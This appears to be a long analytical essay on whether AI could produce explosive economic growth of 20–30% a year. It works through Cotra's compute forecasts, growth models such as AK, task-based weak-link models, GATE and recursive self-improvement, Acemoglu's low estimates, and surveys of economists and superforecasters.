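Even if developers can afford a training run, it might never happen. They also need data and suitable training environments, and they have to believe that the result will justify the cost. Cotra's spending figures assume that developers see a good chance of getting an extraordinary system. The longest training runs might also take too many years, although she thought developers could often avoid this by processing examples in parallel.

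Cotra's definition assumes wide use, but once the system exists, businesses would still need enough hardware to run the copies and would have to reorganize around them. If the AI contributes mainly to research, the new technology also takes time to reach the market. Governments have to allow all this too. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review of the arguments on both sides, includes regulation and limits on other inputs among the factors that could affect growth after developers have built advanced AI.

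The AI must also be productive enough across the economy. Cotra notes that automating a given share of today's work doesn't necessarily put the same share of people out of work, because new technology also creates jobs. Jones's example of farming shows that extensive automation can occur alongside ordinary growth, but it doesn't show what would happen if AI could do the new jobs too. For a forecasting question to resolve as yes, the growth must also appear in the official statistics.

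Cotra acknowledged some of these gaps. In a passage that Hadshar quotes, she expected her model to overstate the chance of transformative AI in the very short term, such as by 2025, because datasets, robustness testing or regulatory compliance could delay a project that had enough computation. She expected it to understate the chance in the long term, such as by 2075, because researchers would probably have found a completely different route by then. For dates 10 to 50 years away, she was unsure which error would be larger, so she used the output as a rough estimate. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Karnofsky likewise treats the output as only roughly the probability that someone will have developed transformative AI by a given year.

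On this reasoning, 78% is too low a probability that the AI will be built by 2100. It doesn't follow that 78% is too low for 20% growth, because a ban or an economic bottleneck could still prevent that growth even if someone found another way to build the AI.

A worked example shows how much these later steps matter. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will have built the system by 2050. The remaining question is how likely measured world growth is to reach 20% within ten years of its arrival. Two possible answers come from Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate between the researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy. They considered whether growth would reach at least ten times its average over the past century, and stay there for a decade or more, once AI automates most tasks. Besiroglu gave this a 65% chance and Clancy 10% to 20%. Their event requires faster and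 longer growth than a single year at 20%, though it doesn't have to begin within ten years. Borrowing 65% and 15% as illustrations gives:

0.50 × 0.65 = 0.325

0.50 × 0.15 = 0.075

Two forecasters who agreed on when the AI would arrive could therefore give probabilities of 32.5% and 7.5% for AI-driven growth of 20% by 2060. Both figures leave out the chance that AI arrives after 2050 and raises growth to 20% before 2060, so each forecaster's full probability would be somewhat higher.

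The ten-year wait also means that the full 50% does not apply to growth by 2050, since a system that arrives in 2049 might not produce 20% growth until 2059. Cotra's model gave about a 20% chance of affordable training by 2036. If the system is built as soon as training is affordable, the same two multipliers give chances of 13% and 3% for 20% growth by 2046. A forecaster could accept Cotra's entire calculation and still think such growth very unlikely by the mid-2040s.

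## Economic models of automation and growth

Growth economists have several equations that link AI to growth, while Cotra's calculation has none. They start with a production function, a formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs, and alter it so that machines can do work that now requires people. How fast output then grows depends mostly on how cheaply the machines work and whether some tasks still require people.

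### When machines can do everything

The standard production function is:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Output Y depends on capital K (machines, buildings, computers), labor L, and productivity A, which measures how much the economy gets out of the same inputs. The exponent on capital, a, is usually about one third, so doubling capital with the same number of workers raises output by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). Wear and tear doubles along with capital, so eventually all new investment goes into replacing what has worn out. From then on, output grows only if the workforce or productivity does.

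Suppose instead that capital can do all of labor's work. Investment can then add to both inputs. Doubling the capital now means twice as many machines and twice as many robots and AI systems to operate them, so output doubles as well. Once people make up a negligible part of the workforce, the function reduces to:

Y = AK

A now stands for the yearly output from each dollar of capital. If people save a share s of output and a share δ of the capital wears out each year, capital grows by sAK − δK. Dividing by K gives the growth rate of capital, and therefore of output:

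g = sA − δ

Growth no longer fades as capital builds up, but it isn't necessarily fast. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that the United States invests 20% of its output, that 5% of its capital wears out each year and that its capital is worth 2.5 years of output, which makes A 0.4. (This is Charles Jones, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.) The formula then gives:

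0.20 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03

With today's ratios, a fully automated economy would grow by 3% a year, no faster than before. To grow by 30%, each dollar of capital would have to produce $1.75 a year. Full automation leads to explosive growth only if machines are cheap relative to what they produce, or if productivity keeps rising.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, calculated how cheap the machines would have to be. They used American figures for capital and the workforce, let investors buy either ordinary capital or AI workers, and assumed no technological progress at all. Growth exceeds 30% a year if:

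c ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

Here c is the cost of the computing hardware and electricity for an AI system that does as much work as one average worker. Erdil and Besiroglu put it at about $15,000, based on hardware prices at the time and a figure of 10^15 operations a second for the human brain. At that cost, saving 20% of output is enough, and Western countries have often saved that much.

The economy would have to save 32% of its output if each AI worker cost $30,000, and all of it at $150,000. Cotra's central estimate for a transformative model was 10^16 operations a second, ten times Erdil and Besiroglu's figure for the brain, which would put the cost at $150,000. If hardware prices halve every two and a half years, as she assumed, falling prices would offset that difference in about eight years. A harder problem is that c covers only computing and leaves out the cost of the robots that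 many jobs would also need.

If AI also does research, it restores the ideas feedback loop, and growth can speed up instead of settling at a steady rate. Erdil and Besiroglu write output as AK^β, where A is productivity, K is the inputs that investment can increase, and a β below 1 allows for land and other inputs that it can't. They use an estimate from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually multiplies productivity by about 1.25, or 2^0.32. Growth accelerates if β + 0.32 is greater than 1. With β at 1, doubling all investment eventually multiplies output by 2.5, which is more than enough to double investment again. With β at 0.6, output rises only 1.9-fold and growth slows down. Scarce land and resources would therefore stop the acceleration only if they held production back substantially, pushing β below 0.68.

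### When some tasks still need people

These results assume that capital can replace labor everywhere. To model an economy in which it can't, economists divide production into tasks and combine them with a constant-elasticity function:

Y = (Σ αᵢ·Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done and αᵢ is its weight. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. A restaurant with a thousand robot cooks and one waiter can't serve many more meals than the waiter can carry. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way "weak links".

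Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share x of all costs. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the terms for those tasks shrink to zero and drop out of the sum. If the amount of every other task stays the same, output rises by a factor of:

(1/(1−x))^(σ/(1−σ))

Jones and Tonetti set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. At that value, infinite productivity in software, which makes up about 2% of American GDP, would raise output by only about 1%. Infinite productivity in all work that people could do remotely at a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP, would raise output by 18%. If that gain came in a single year, it would pass the forecasting tournament's 15% threshold but not a 30% one. Spread over ten years, it would add less than two percentage points a year to growth.

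This calculation ignores what happens to the workers whom machines replace. If they all move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a further factor of 1/(1−x). The table shows output as a multiple of its starting level in a simplified economy where people do all the work at first and every task counts equally.

| Share of tasks automated | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone moves | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone moves |
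|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| One half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2 | 4 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 | 100 | 10,000 |

Davidson's fourfold gain from automating half of all tasks matches the last column. With 95% of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, output rises by a factor of 3.6 if no workers move to the remaining tasks, enough for about five years of 30% growth. If all of them move, it rises by a factor of 72, enough for about sixteen years. The remaining human tasks limit the total gain, but the limit can be high enough for a long period of explosive growth. But getting near that limit takes very extensive automation. Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth will speed up only after machines take over the vast majority of weak links.

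Once the gain runs out, growth falls to the rate at which people get better at the tasks they still do, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. They give examples of work that people will probably keep doing for decades, including looking after a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Customers may also prefer a person. In Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, the economist Anton Korinek expected anything that only humans could provide, such as human connection, to become relatively more expensive. Benjamin Jones acknowledged in the same article that robots able to match people physically and mentally could bring "really rapid growth". So part of his disagreement with Davidson may be about whether such robots are coming rather than how they would affect the economy.

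### How long weak links might last

Jones and Tonetti estimated when these effects would occur by simulating an American economy in which new ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more ideas. They ran the simulation with two sets of parameter values.

In one set of projections, machines keep improving at their tasks about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people do, as they have in American business since 1950. Growth rises from 2% to 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with no acceleration. In the other set, machines everywhere improve as fast as they did in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people.

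The difference comes down to the strength of the feedback, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. They derive it for the case in which people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero without ever reaching it. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at a steady rate that depends on population growth n:

g = Φn/(1−Φ)

The business figures give a Φ of 0.95. With population growing at 1%, the economy eventually grows by 19% a year, though it takes a very long time to reach that rate. Small errors in Φ change the result substantially, since 0.90 would give 9% and 0.97 would give 32%.

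The computer industry's figures give a Φ of 2.06. With Φ − 1 in place of B, Roodman's formula for the time until infinite output, 1/(Bg), gives 23 years from a starting growth rate of 4.2%. The full simulation takes about 40 years because weak links delay the explosion by roughly two decades.

The historical measurements are less reliable than the mathematics. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list each industry's tasks and date their automation. If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the machines' advantage in American business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The simulations also cover only the United States, so using them to forecast world output would require further assumptions about other countries.

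### From spending on AI to world output

Past rates of automation would be a poor guide if AI developed very differently from earlier machines. Integrated models instead base their dates on computing power. An early example is Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model (2023). Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), credit it as one of the foundations of economists' work on AI that improves itself. In Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), spending on AI buys computing power, which automates tasks and so raises world output, and the higher output pays for more AI.

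The loop begins with investment in chips and data centers, in hardware research and in software research. Research makes computing more efficient, with diminishing returns. If H is the amount of computing hardware that a dollar buys and R is spending on hardware research, the rule is:

growth rate of H = θ·H^(−φ)·R^λ

When φ is above zero, each improvement makes the next one harder. Software efficiency follows the same kind of rule with its own constants. Multiplying the stock of hardware by software efficiency gives "effective compute", which is used both to train AI and to run it.

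Next, the model converts compute into the share of tasks that AI can do. This share rises linearly with the logarithm of the largest training run's compute until it reaches 100%, and users choose where the line starts and ends. If it starts at 10^28 operations and ends at 10^36, a run of 10^32 would automate half of the tasks that AI couldn't do at the start, and each further tenfold increase would automate another eighth of those tasks. AI can also do somewhat harder tasks than its training alone would allow by using more computation each time, and harder tasks need more of it. Any compute left over from training is used to run copies of the AI as digital workers.

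Output then comes from a variant of the standard function:

Y = A·T^(1−α−μ)·K^α·F^μ

T combines all tasks, whether people or AI do them, using the constant-elasticity function with σ below 1. F is an input in fixed supply, such as land. Productivity A stays constant, so growth must come from more capital and more work. As AI takes over the last tasks, investment can increase labor as well as capital, and the economy approaches the AK pattern.

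A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption and investment to get the most from consumption over time. Expanding capital quickly costs more per unit than expanding it slowly, which slows investment.

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, a draft collection of published estimates, reports that world output grows by 30% a year by 2035 with the default settings. Cunningham also quotes growth above 20% with only 30% of tasks automated, and growth of 12% with 40% automated, presumably under less favorable settings. Growth can be this fast while people still do most tasks partly because workers, by default, can move freely to whatever tasks remain. Users can instead assume that nobody ever changes tasks, which Epoch AI considers extremely conservative. In the simplified economy above, automating a third of tasks raised output by up to 80% at a σ of 0.3, which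 is about two years of growth at 30%, so automation has to keep advancing for growth to continue at that rate.

The default planner is even more questionable. It would have invested about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output. Cunningham describes spending 10% of world output on compute as about a fiftyfold increase, so actual spending was around 0.2%. The planner invests so heavily because it is assumed to know in advance that automation will work and it counts benefits of research that no private company could capture. Optional settings that make it less certain or lower its expected returns reduce investment and delay automation. It would be better to turn on at least these settings before relying on the 2035 date.

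GATE leaves out some things that could speed up growth and others that could slow it. In the model, AI does no research outside AI, so it never speeds up medicine, materials science or other fields that might raise productivity. Epoch AI left out this research partly because, with many plausible settings, it would make future consumption infinite, which the planner's calculation can't handle. The model also has no shortage of training data. Nor does it limit how quickly chips can exchange data, although such limits could severely restrict training runs beyond about 10^28 to 10^31 operations. It isn't clear which set of omissions matters more.

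### AI that does AI research

By 2026 AI systems were already speeding up some AI research, and economists began to model how far this could go. Cunningham and colleagues look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up even with no additional researchers or computing power. In their model, better algorithms affect later progress in two ways. They make further improvements harder or easier to find, and they produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. Acceleration requires the two effects together to pass a threshold:

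direct effect + (effect of algorithms on AI capability × effect of capability on research) > 1

Each effect is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. If algorithms that are 1% better speed up the discovery of new ones by 1%, progress continues at a constant rate. If the direct effect is 0.5, for example, AI's help with research has to add more than 0.5 for progress to accelerate.

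Cunningham and colleagues then compared this condition with recent data. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests, and found that each additional point would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive to meet it. They estimated the actual figure at about 9% since the arrival of coding agents, based on what companies had reported about their engineers. That is below the threshold, but they found evidence that it had been rising. Their estimate is rough and could easily be wrong by enough to change whether the condition is met.

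*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models the rest of the economy as well as AI research. Progress in one field of research helps others, and higher output pays for more research in every field. A simple simulation based on trends in AI progress assumed full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors. The model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Bottlenecks did not change this result if automation advanced quickly enough.

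Those six years start once software research is fully automated, while Cunningham and colleagues measured the much weaker help that AI gives now. The results are compatible, and Basil Halperin worked on both papers, but neither shows how much an acceleration in AI research would affect world output. Cunningham and colleagues note that AI could get rapidly better at improving algorithms without getting much better at other valuable work, and that politics and regulation could slow the use of AI. Trammell and Korinek conclude in their review that automating production would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research, but that automating research alone might not.

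### The gap between low and high estimates

Many published estimates of AI's effect on growth are far smaller than anything in these models. The best known comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, who calculated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by no more than 0.71% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In Cunningham's summary of the inputs, AI could affect 20% of tasks, and businesses would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation would save 27% of the labor cost of each. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives 1.2%, and allowing for costs other than labor reduces this to about 0.7%.

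Acemoglu's method is sensible for estimating what existing AI will do over a few years, but it could hardly produce explosive growth whatever the inputs. If businesses automated all of the 20% of tasks that AI can do, and saved twice as much on each as he assumes, the gain would be only about 0.6 percentage points a year. The calculation has no feedback from output to investment or from AI to research, and it holds the share of tasks that AI can do fixed. His low figure is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI could do nearly everything.

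Cunningham's collection contains fourteen estimates. The sources include Goldman Sachs, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Penn Wharton Budget Model, and the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel. Korinek contributed to two of the estimates, one with Martin Baily and Erik Brynjolfsson and one with Donghyun Suh. The table gives nine of the fourteen.

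| Estimate | Added growth, in percentage points a year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 | US productivity |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | 0.15 | US output |
| IMF | 0.2 | European productivity |
| OECD (2024) | 0.25–0.6 | US productivity |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 | Productivity |
| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 | US output per worker |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 | US output |
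| Korinek and Suh | 18 | Output with full automation in 20 years |
| *GATE* | 30 | World output, default settings |

Twelve of the fourteen estimates are below 3 percentage points, and the other two are at 18 or above. The two high estimates are total growth rates, so the amounts that AI adds to normal growth should be about three points lower. The low estimates are less independent than they look. The IMF study uses Acemoglu's method and nearly the same inputs, and the Penn Wharton study uses his 23% figure. The Bank for International Settlements estimate takes its productivity gain from Goldman Sachs and from Baily and his coauthors.

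O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, attribute the gap mainly to different assumptions about AI. High estimates are based on the assumption that artificial general intelligence will arrive, while low ones cover only recent models. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay about Jones and Tonetti's paper, attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. Each explanation fits some cases. Acemoglu's figure is low because so few tasks are involved, and weak links have little to do with it. Jones and Tonetti allow for automation of nearly everything, so weak links are what keep growth down for so long in their simulations.

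Korinek and Suh's scenario could also settle a forecasting question differently depending on the question's wording. Growth of 18% a year would pass a 15% threshold but fall far short of 30%. Output would double in 4.2 years, narrowly missing a four-year doubling. In a faster scenario, with full automation in five years, they found that output doubles every four years.

### Why a model run is not a probability

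GATE's default run gives 30% growth by 2035, but Ege Erdil, its lead author, doesn't expect growth that fast in the United States over the next ten years. Cunningham quotes him as saying that some reasonable settings produce such growth, but that his own timelines are longer and the model could be wrong. His view is consistent with the run, which shows only what follows from one set of settings. To get a probability, someone has to judge how likely each set is and how far to trust the equations.

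Running a model on the best estimate of every input does not necessarily give the most likely outcome, as Tadepalli (2026) illustrates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In his model of AI research, progress accelerates without more researchers or computing power only if two rates of return both exceed 1. His best estimate is 3.45 for the return concerning the range of research tasks that AI can do, and 1.07 for the return concerning how efficiently AI does them. A run with these values produces an explosion, but when Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, only 49% of the draws did. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced one, compared with 85% of the fifth with the fastest. The 49% is a probability only for someone who accepts his equations and ranges, and it concerns AI progress, not world output.

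Jones and Tonetti describe their two sets of numbers as extremes and expect reality to be a mixture, but they don't give either a probability. A reader might assume a 20% chance that machines everywhere improve as fast as computers did, and a 75% chance that every essential task can eventually be done without people. Multiplying these gives a 15% chance of an American growth explosion before 2060. Raising the 20% to 50% gives 38%, and the model provides no basis for choosing between the two assumptions.

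Erdil and Besiroglu weighed three arguments for explosive growth and nine against. They found that standard growth models generally produce it once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, and that none of the objections ruled it out. Regulation could prevent it, for instance, but probably only with lasting global cooperation. They still put the odds of explosive growth at about even, and cautioned against much confidence in that figure.

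Erdil and Besiroglu give even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen by 2100, so their probability of growth given automation must be higher. If it were 65%, the figure Besiroglu gave for a stricter event in his debate with Clancy, the chance of automation by 2100 would have to be about 77%. The two kinds of probability are easy to confuse, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves describe Davidson's 30% as conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, although it already allows for the chance that such AI doesn't arrive.

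## Surveys of economists

Users of growth models must judge which assumptions are likely. Surveys collect such judgments from economists, whose central forecasts for the coming decades are close to recent growth rates. But the main surveys of long-run growth did not include a question about the probability of 15% or 30% growth in a single year, so anyone who wants that probability has to infer it from forecasts of other quantities.

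### Surveys made for climate policy

The survey that Davidson consulted was meant for climate modeling, not AI forecasting. Climate models need a range of possible growth rates because growth strongly affects future emissions. When writing *Expert Elicitation of Long Run Economic Growth* (2013), Christensen knew of only one earlier survey that could supply such a range, an unpublished questionnaire that Nordhaus sent to seven economists in 1995. Christensen planned to approach specialists in growth, trade and development, along with climate modelers and a standing panel of prominent economists.

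The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015) asked experts for the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles of average yearly growth in output per person to 2100, for the world and for major regions. A 90th percentile of 4% means a 90% chance that growth averages less than 4%. Eleven experts had replied by July 2015, with central estimates from 0.6% to 4.3% a year. The published study, *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018), puts average growth at 2.1% a year for 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points.

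Davidson took this as evidence for the standard story, but with reservations. The experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. Before answering, they had seen growth data for 1900 to 2000, but nothing about the longer-run acceleration in growth or any technology that might restart it. The interim answers from 2015 don't quite fit Davidson's statement that all the experts were 90% sure of average growth below 5%, since the curve fitted to the most optimistic expert has about 27% of its probability above 5%. Perhaps that expert's answer changed before publication.

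Nobody gave a percentile above the 90th, so the answers contain no direct information about outcomes less likely than one in ten. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy notes that the answers are strictly compatible with a 9% chance of explosive growth. He thought this unlikely because they fit normal distributions, which would put the chance far below 1%. But that low probability comes from the shape of the normal curve. With a mean of 2.1% and a standard deviation of 1.1 points, growth of 30% is 25 standard deviations above the mean, and we cannot infer how likely that is from a handful of economists' answers to questions about ordinary growth.

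The 90-year average is an even bigger problem. If output per person grows by 2% a year for 80 years and then by 30% a year for the last ten, growth over the whole period averages 4.8%, still below 5%. A single year of 30% growth would raise a 2% average to only about 2.3%. An expert could therefore be certain that growth will average less than 5% and still expect a decade of explosive growth before 2100. Probably none of the experts expected this, but their answers would not have shown it if they had.

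*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), a study of the damage done by carbon emissions, used a later survey covering an even longer period. Ten growth economists, including Acemoglu, Brynjolfsson, Robert Gordon and Charles Jones, gave forecasts in 2019 and 2020. Nine of them also estimated eleven quantities whose true values the researchers knew, and the combined forecast used only the forecasts of the six who judged their own uncertainty well enough on these. It gave a 98% chance that long-run growth to 2300 would average between −0.6% and 4.4% a year.

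A decade of 30% growth would raise a 2% average over 280 years only to 2.9%, so this range also provides very little evidence about explosive growth. Rennert and colleagues also capped growth in their own projections, using the economists' range and the fastest growth that any country had sustained. They considered the extremes implausible, since growth of 5% a year until 2300 would raise income per person above $10 billion. The cap makes sense for a climate model, but it means that the projections can't serve as evidence against explosive growth.

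### A survey that specified the AI

In 2025 the Clark Center, which polls a panel of leading American economists, asked whether AI would substantially increase growth or unemployment over the next decade. Most agreed on the direction of AI's effect on productivity but were unsure about its size, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Agreement that AI will substantially increase growth can't be converted into a growth rate, because one economist might call an extra half a percentage point substantial while another might require five points.

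Karger and colleagues asked respondents for numerical forecasts and told them how capable to assume AI would be. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Of the AI experts, 27 worked in the industry and 25 researched AI policy. The survey took eight hours on average, and the organizers paid experts $100 an hour. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts they contacted finished it, and 121 of those met the criteria for inclusion.

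Of the economists who responded, 43 worked on growth and technology and 24 on AI. Only two came from the group of well-known economists, which included Nobel laureates. The respondents were younger and more often European than the economists invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and continent. The weighting made little difference, but it could not correct for any difference in views about AI between economists who spend a working day forecasting its effects and those who don't.

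Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030:

- With slow progress, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
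- With rapid progress, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory in the world.

An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. The scenarios described only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge how quickly businesses would use it. They gave a probability for each scenario and then forecast US growth, both overall and assuming each scenario. The growth forecasts are yearly averages for 2025–2029 and 2045–2049.

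### Fast AI and ordinary growth

On average, economists gave a 39% chance to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Their growth forecasts differed little between scenarios. The table shows the median forecast in each group.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario | 80% interval, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
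| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists' forecast of 2.5% growth implies some effect from AI, since it is about a percentage point higher than two long-range projections that Karger and colleagues used for comparison, which had growth slowing to 1.3% and 1.6% by the late 2040s. When the economists assumed that AI would outperform people at most work by 2030, their median forecast for the late 2040s was only 3.5%, below the American economy's average of about 4.1% a year from 1951 to 1973. Every group's median was far below the 30% in Davidson's definition of explosive growth.

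The intervals in the table are also medians, so they don't show the more extreme answers. A quarter of the economists put their 90th percentile for the rapid scenario at 10% or more, which means they saw at least a one-in-ten chance of growth that fast in the late 2040s. A quarter of the AI experts made 10% or more their central forecast. When Karger and colleagues pooled the economists' full distributions, the chance of average growth above 10% in 2045–2049 was about 5% in the rapid scenario and about 1% overall. Most of that 1% comes from the rapid scenario, because its 14% probability multiplied by 5% is 0.7%.

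This 1% is the closest the survey comes to an economists' probability of explosive growth, but it is only a rough proxy because it concerns growth of 10% in one country over one five-year period. The researchers also capped the pooled distributions at 10% to keep a few very high forecasts from dominating the results, so forecasts of 12% and 40% look the same in the pooled figures.

### The economists' reasons

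Respondents also explained their forecasts in writing, and economists most often cited slow and uneven adoption. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to measurably raise productivity. Others mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centers. Several doubted that a developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

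Some factors could limit growth even if businesses adopted AI quickly. An aging population and lower immigration reduce the number of workers, while trade wars, climate change and political instability could offset part of the gain from AI. AI itself could also shrink the workforce. In the rapid scenario, economists expected the share of adults who are working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the decline to AI. Output need not fall if people leave the workforce because machines have taken over their work, but some economists expected these departures to slow growth.

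Slow adoption is a good reason to expect ordinary growth before 2030, but a weaker one for the late 2040s, at least fifteen years after the rapid scenario arrives. AI in that scenario might help redesign factories or start companies, which electricity could not do. The limits on energy and construction are harder to dismiss, because physical things still have to be built, however clever the design. An aging population matters less if robots can do the work.

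In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, respondents in the top fifth of growth forecasts tended to explain their forecasts by predicting scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh every obstacle to growth. Some also questioned whether US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, asking whether it would include production in space or whether the United States would still exist.

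Davidson's complaint about the older survey also applies here. The survey website displayed past growth prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. Someone who has just seen a chart of US growth between 0% and 6% has to be quite confident to enter 30%.

### What the forecasters disagreed about

Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI and growth mainly because they have different expectations of AI itself, and much less because they disagree about economics. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing up the variance of the growth forecasts, a measure of their spread.

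They fitted a normal distribution to each economist's percentiles and merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one. From an economist's overall forecast, forecast for the rapid scenario and probability of that scenario, they worked out what the economist must expect in the merged one. Let Y be growth, let R record whether the rapid scenario happens, and let I be an economist picked at random. The total variance is then:

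V(Y) = E[V(Y | R, I)] + E[V(E[Y | R, I] | R)] + V(E[Y | R])

Here E stands for an average and V for a variance. The first term is each economist's own uncertainty about growth once the scenario is known. The second is how much economists' average forecasts differ within a scenario. The last term is the variance that comes from not knowing which scenario will happen, and the researchers split it into individual uncertainty and disagreement between economists. The results for the economists were:

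| Source of variance | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement among economists. Disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1% of the variance, compared with 0.3% for disagreement about how likely each scenario is. Karger and colleagues concluded, contrary to Cunningham, that economists mainly disagree about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

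The 0.3% adds little to the earlier finding that these economists don't expect even rapid AI progress to change growth much. Disagreement about the chance of rapid AI can cause large differences in growth forecasts only if people think rapid AI would greatly affect growth. The variance figures for 2025–2029 imply that the economists expected the rapid scenario to add about one percentage point. The middle half of them gave that scenario a probability between about 7% and 20%, and that 13-point gap changes a growth forecast by only 0.13 points. If they had expected rapid AI to bring 30% growth instead of 3%, the same gap would change it by about 3.5 points.

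Merging the slow and moderate scenarios also biases the result, because much of the economists' disagreement about AI is then counted as disagreement about growth within a scenario. Their disagreement about AI is large, with the middle half of economists putting the chance of slow progress anywhere from 17% to 60%.

The forecasts for the late 2040s have a more basic problem, which is that the scenarios end in 2030. Two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may expect completely different AI by 2045, and the calculation treats any resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could have interpreted the scenarios differently, but think this had a limited effect, because those who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking tasks and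 slower progress in robotics. This eases the concern for 2030, but doesn't establish what respondents assumed about the following fifteen years.

### A superforecaster who expected 32% a year

Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, was shocked by how far the other answers were from his own. He explained why in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026), on his blog, Bayesian Investor. He had not kept his answers to this survey, so he gave his February 2026 answers to equivalent questions in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey by the same institute. He put the chance of rapid progress by 2030 at 49% and of slow progress at 3%. His median forecast for US economic growth from 2030 to 2050 was 32% a year, with a 10th percentile of 11% and a 90th percentile of 85%.

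Over twenty years, growth of 32% a year would make the economy about 260 times as large, compared with 1.6 times at the economists' 2.5%. Even McCluskey's 10th percentile implies an eightfold increase, far above the top of the economists' 80% interval for the rapid scenario.

McCluskey expected AI and robots to replace most human labor during the 2030s, whether progress up to 2030 was moderate or rapid. He reasoned that human-level AI would raise output the way very fast population growth would. The limit on growth would then be something like the speed at which factories can build robots, and he thought manufacturing could expand by well over 20% a year. He also thought the usual models of how technology spreads would matter much less, because new companies staffed mostly by AI could make existing ones obsolete.

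His case shows a problem with using the decomposition over long periods. His forecasts for 2050 are similar under moderate and rapid progress, so the method would attribute nearly all of his disagreement with the economists to economics, even though much of it is about AI after 2030. He suspected that many participants had imagined progress stopping around then, which let them avoid making an unusual forecast. He also found an explanation from an economist who had entered 20% growth as the best case for 2050, described it as "material utopia for all", and added that such numbers become somewhat meaningless.

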